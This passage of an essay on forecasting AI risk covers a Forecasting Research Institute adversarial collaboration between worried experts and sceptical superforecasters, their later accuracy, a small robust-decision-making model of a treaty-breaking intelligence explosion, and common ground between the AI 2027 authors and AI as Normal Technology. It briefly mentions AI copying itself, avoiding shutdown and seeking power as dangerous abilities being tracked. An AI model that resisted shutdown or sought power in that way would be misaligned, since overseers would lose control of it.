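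The most informative question, with 6.34% of the maximum, was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffective. By the time anyone knows the answer, much of the harm will have happened. A government would probably get more use from a less informative question that it could answer earlier. The study also had few participants, and its experts were all very worried about AI while its superforecasters were relatively sceptical. We therefore can't tell from it whether the two groups preferred different questions because of their training or their views on risk.

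### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute also ran an *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The participants were eleven people worried about AI, all experts in the field, and eleven sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were experts. They spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and arguing online and in video calls. They also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change the mind of at least one side.

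| Median answer | Sceptical group | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same chance at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance by 2100 of AI that outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
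| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap between the groups hardly closed, and many participants did not attribute even the small changes to arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the gap persisted.

Different expectations for the next few years explained little of the disagreement either. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair by only about 1.2 points. The worried group cared most about progress in alignment, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power, so evidence that changed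 one group's views often wouldn't change the other's. AI's near-term economic effects, though widely discussed, were not a strong crux for either group.

The groups disagreed mostly about what happens after powerful AI arrives. They differed on how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction.

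The worried group also gave more weight to arguments with many steps. But a commenter on the institute's post noted that this group had described its own position as being that *avoiding* extinction requires many things to go right. The sceptics' summary of that position left this out. Each side may have thought the other's outcome was improbable because it required many steps. Writing a scenario for each outcome would show what each requires.

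Academics who collaborate with their opponents don't often change their theories either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when each side's theory holds. The AI participants had less chance to learn this because no experiment could show them what the world will be like in 2100.

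### What the forecasters have learned since

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 shorter-term questions that had been settled by mid-2025, so the results give little reason to prefer either group's view of the long term.

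Both groups had underestimated AI on several benchmarks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming benchmark in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the problems. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 both groups expected AI to have a larger impact than they had expected nine months earlier. Events may have persuaded people more than argument did in 2023, though the studies asked different questions.

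The institute's panel also showed how easily a question about scenarios can go wrong. The institute asked what share of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" progress as the best description of events. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute announced as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a panellist could be sure that progress would fall just short of the rapid scenario and still answer 25%, because they expected a quarter of the panel to choose it anyway.

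### Searching for failures with a computer

Human opponents can write only a few scenarios, but a computer can search many simulated futures for the conditions in which a policy fails. Robert Lempert and colleagues developed a method for doing this at RAND, called *robust decision making*. Analysts build a model of how the policy works, choose a range for each uncertain quantity, and run the model for hundreds or thousands of combinations. An algorithm then looks for a simple description of the conditions in which the policy fails, and these descriptions become the scenarios. Decision-makers change the policy to deal with the failures, and the analysts run the search again. Decision-makers don't have to agree on probabilities before the analysis starts.

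A very small version can test part of Plan A. Suppose one country breaks the deal and starts an intelligence explosion. The other has to detect this and destroy the data centres before the explosion ends. Detection and response each take 2, 5, 10 or 20 days. The explosion takes 6, 14 or 30 days, close to the range that Davidson's and Larsen's figures give for 2033. This gives 48 possible futures (4 × 4 × 3). The plan fails in those where detection and response together take longer than the explosion.

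| Length of explosion | Futures in which the plan fails |
|---|---|
| 6 days | 15 of 16 |
| 14 days | 10 of 16 |
| 30 days | 1 of 16 |

If better inspections ruled out detection delays of more than five days, the plan would still fail in seven of the eight remaining futures with a six-day explosion. In this model, slowing the explosion by limiting computing power helps more than speeding up inspections. The futures aren't equally likely, so the plan's failure in 26 of the 48 doesn't mean it has a 54% chance of failing.

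The model also leaves out Davidson's main doubt, whether the victim would choose to retaliate at all. A larger search would not reveal this omission, because the computer varies only the quantities someone put in. Planners have used the method for water supply in the American West, where they can check a model against decades of records. Nobody has a similarly tested model of an intelligence explosion or of how governments would react to one.

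Convergence Analysis describes several attempts to handle many uncertainties about AI, each of which has limitations. Clarke and colleagues mapped 26 factors that affect existential risk, each with its own model, but the map is fragile because so much of it has to be right before anyone can use it. Kilian and colleagues used expert surveys to reduce millions of combinations to four scenarios, which are only as predictive as the experts' opinions. Hua and Belfield, studying European competition law, had 486 combinations and mostly examined one factor at a time, which can miss important interactions. For example, early human-level AI might be welcome if alignment is easy but disastrous if it is hard.

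### What the authors of *AI 2027* and their critics agree on

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, published an article in the magazine Asterisk with Kokotajlo, Lifland and others who worked on *AI 2027*. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists points that both sides accept. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until it reaches a very capable form of general intelligence, which they call strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if developers built and deployed it in the near future.

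Much of the apparent dispute about the nature of AI is therefore about whether and when a condition will be met. Both sides expected AI to master most existing benchmarks soon, but accepted that it might still fail at mundane tasks. They also agreed that AI would matter at least as much as the internet and that alignment was unsolved.

Both sides also agreed that AI should not control critical systems or make important decisions, that companies should be more transparent, and that governments should become better at tracking what the industry is doing. They thought the spread of AI through the economy was generally good, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad. Governments can act on most of these points without deciding which side is right about the next ten years.

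The two groups still disagreed about speed. The *AI 2027* group thought AI could transform the world within a decade, with progress accelerating sharply once AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expected gradual change, like that brought by electricity or the internet. METR's recent estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before is evidence about the acceleration. How much it should change either side's mind depends on how likely a doubling was under each view. If it was 80% likely under the *AI 2027* view and 40% likely under the normal-technology view, someone who had thought the two views equally likely should now consider the *AI 2027* view twice as likely as the other.
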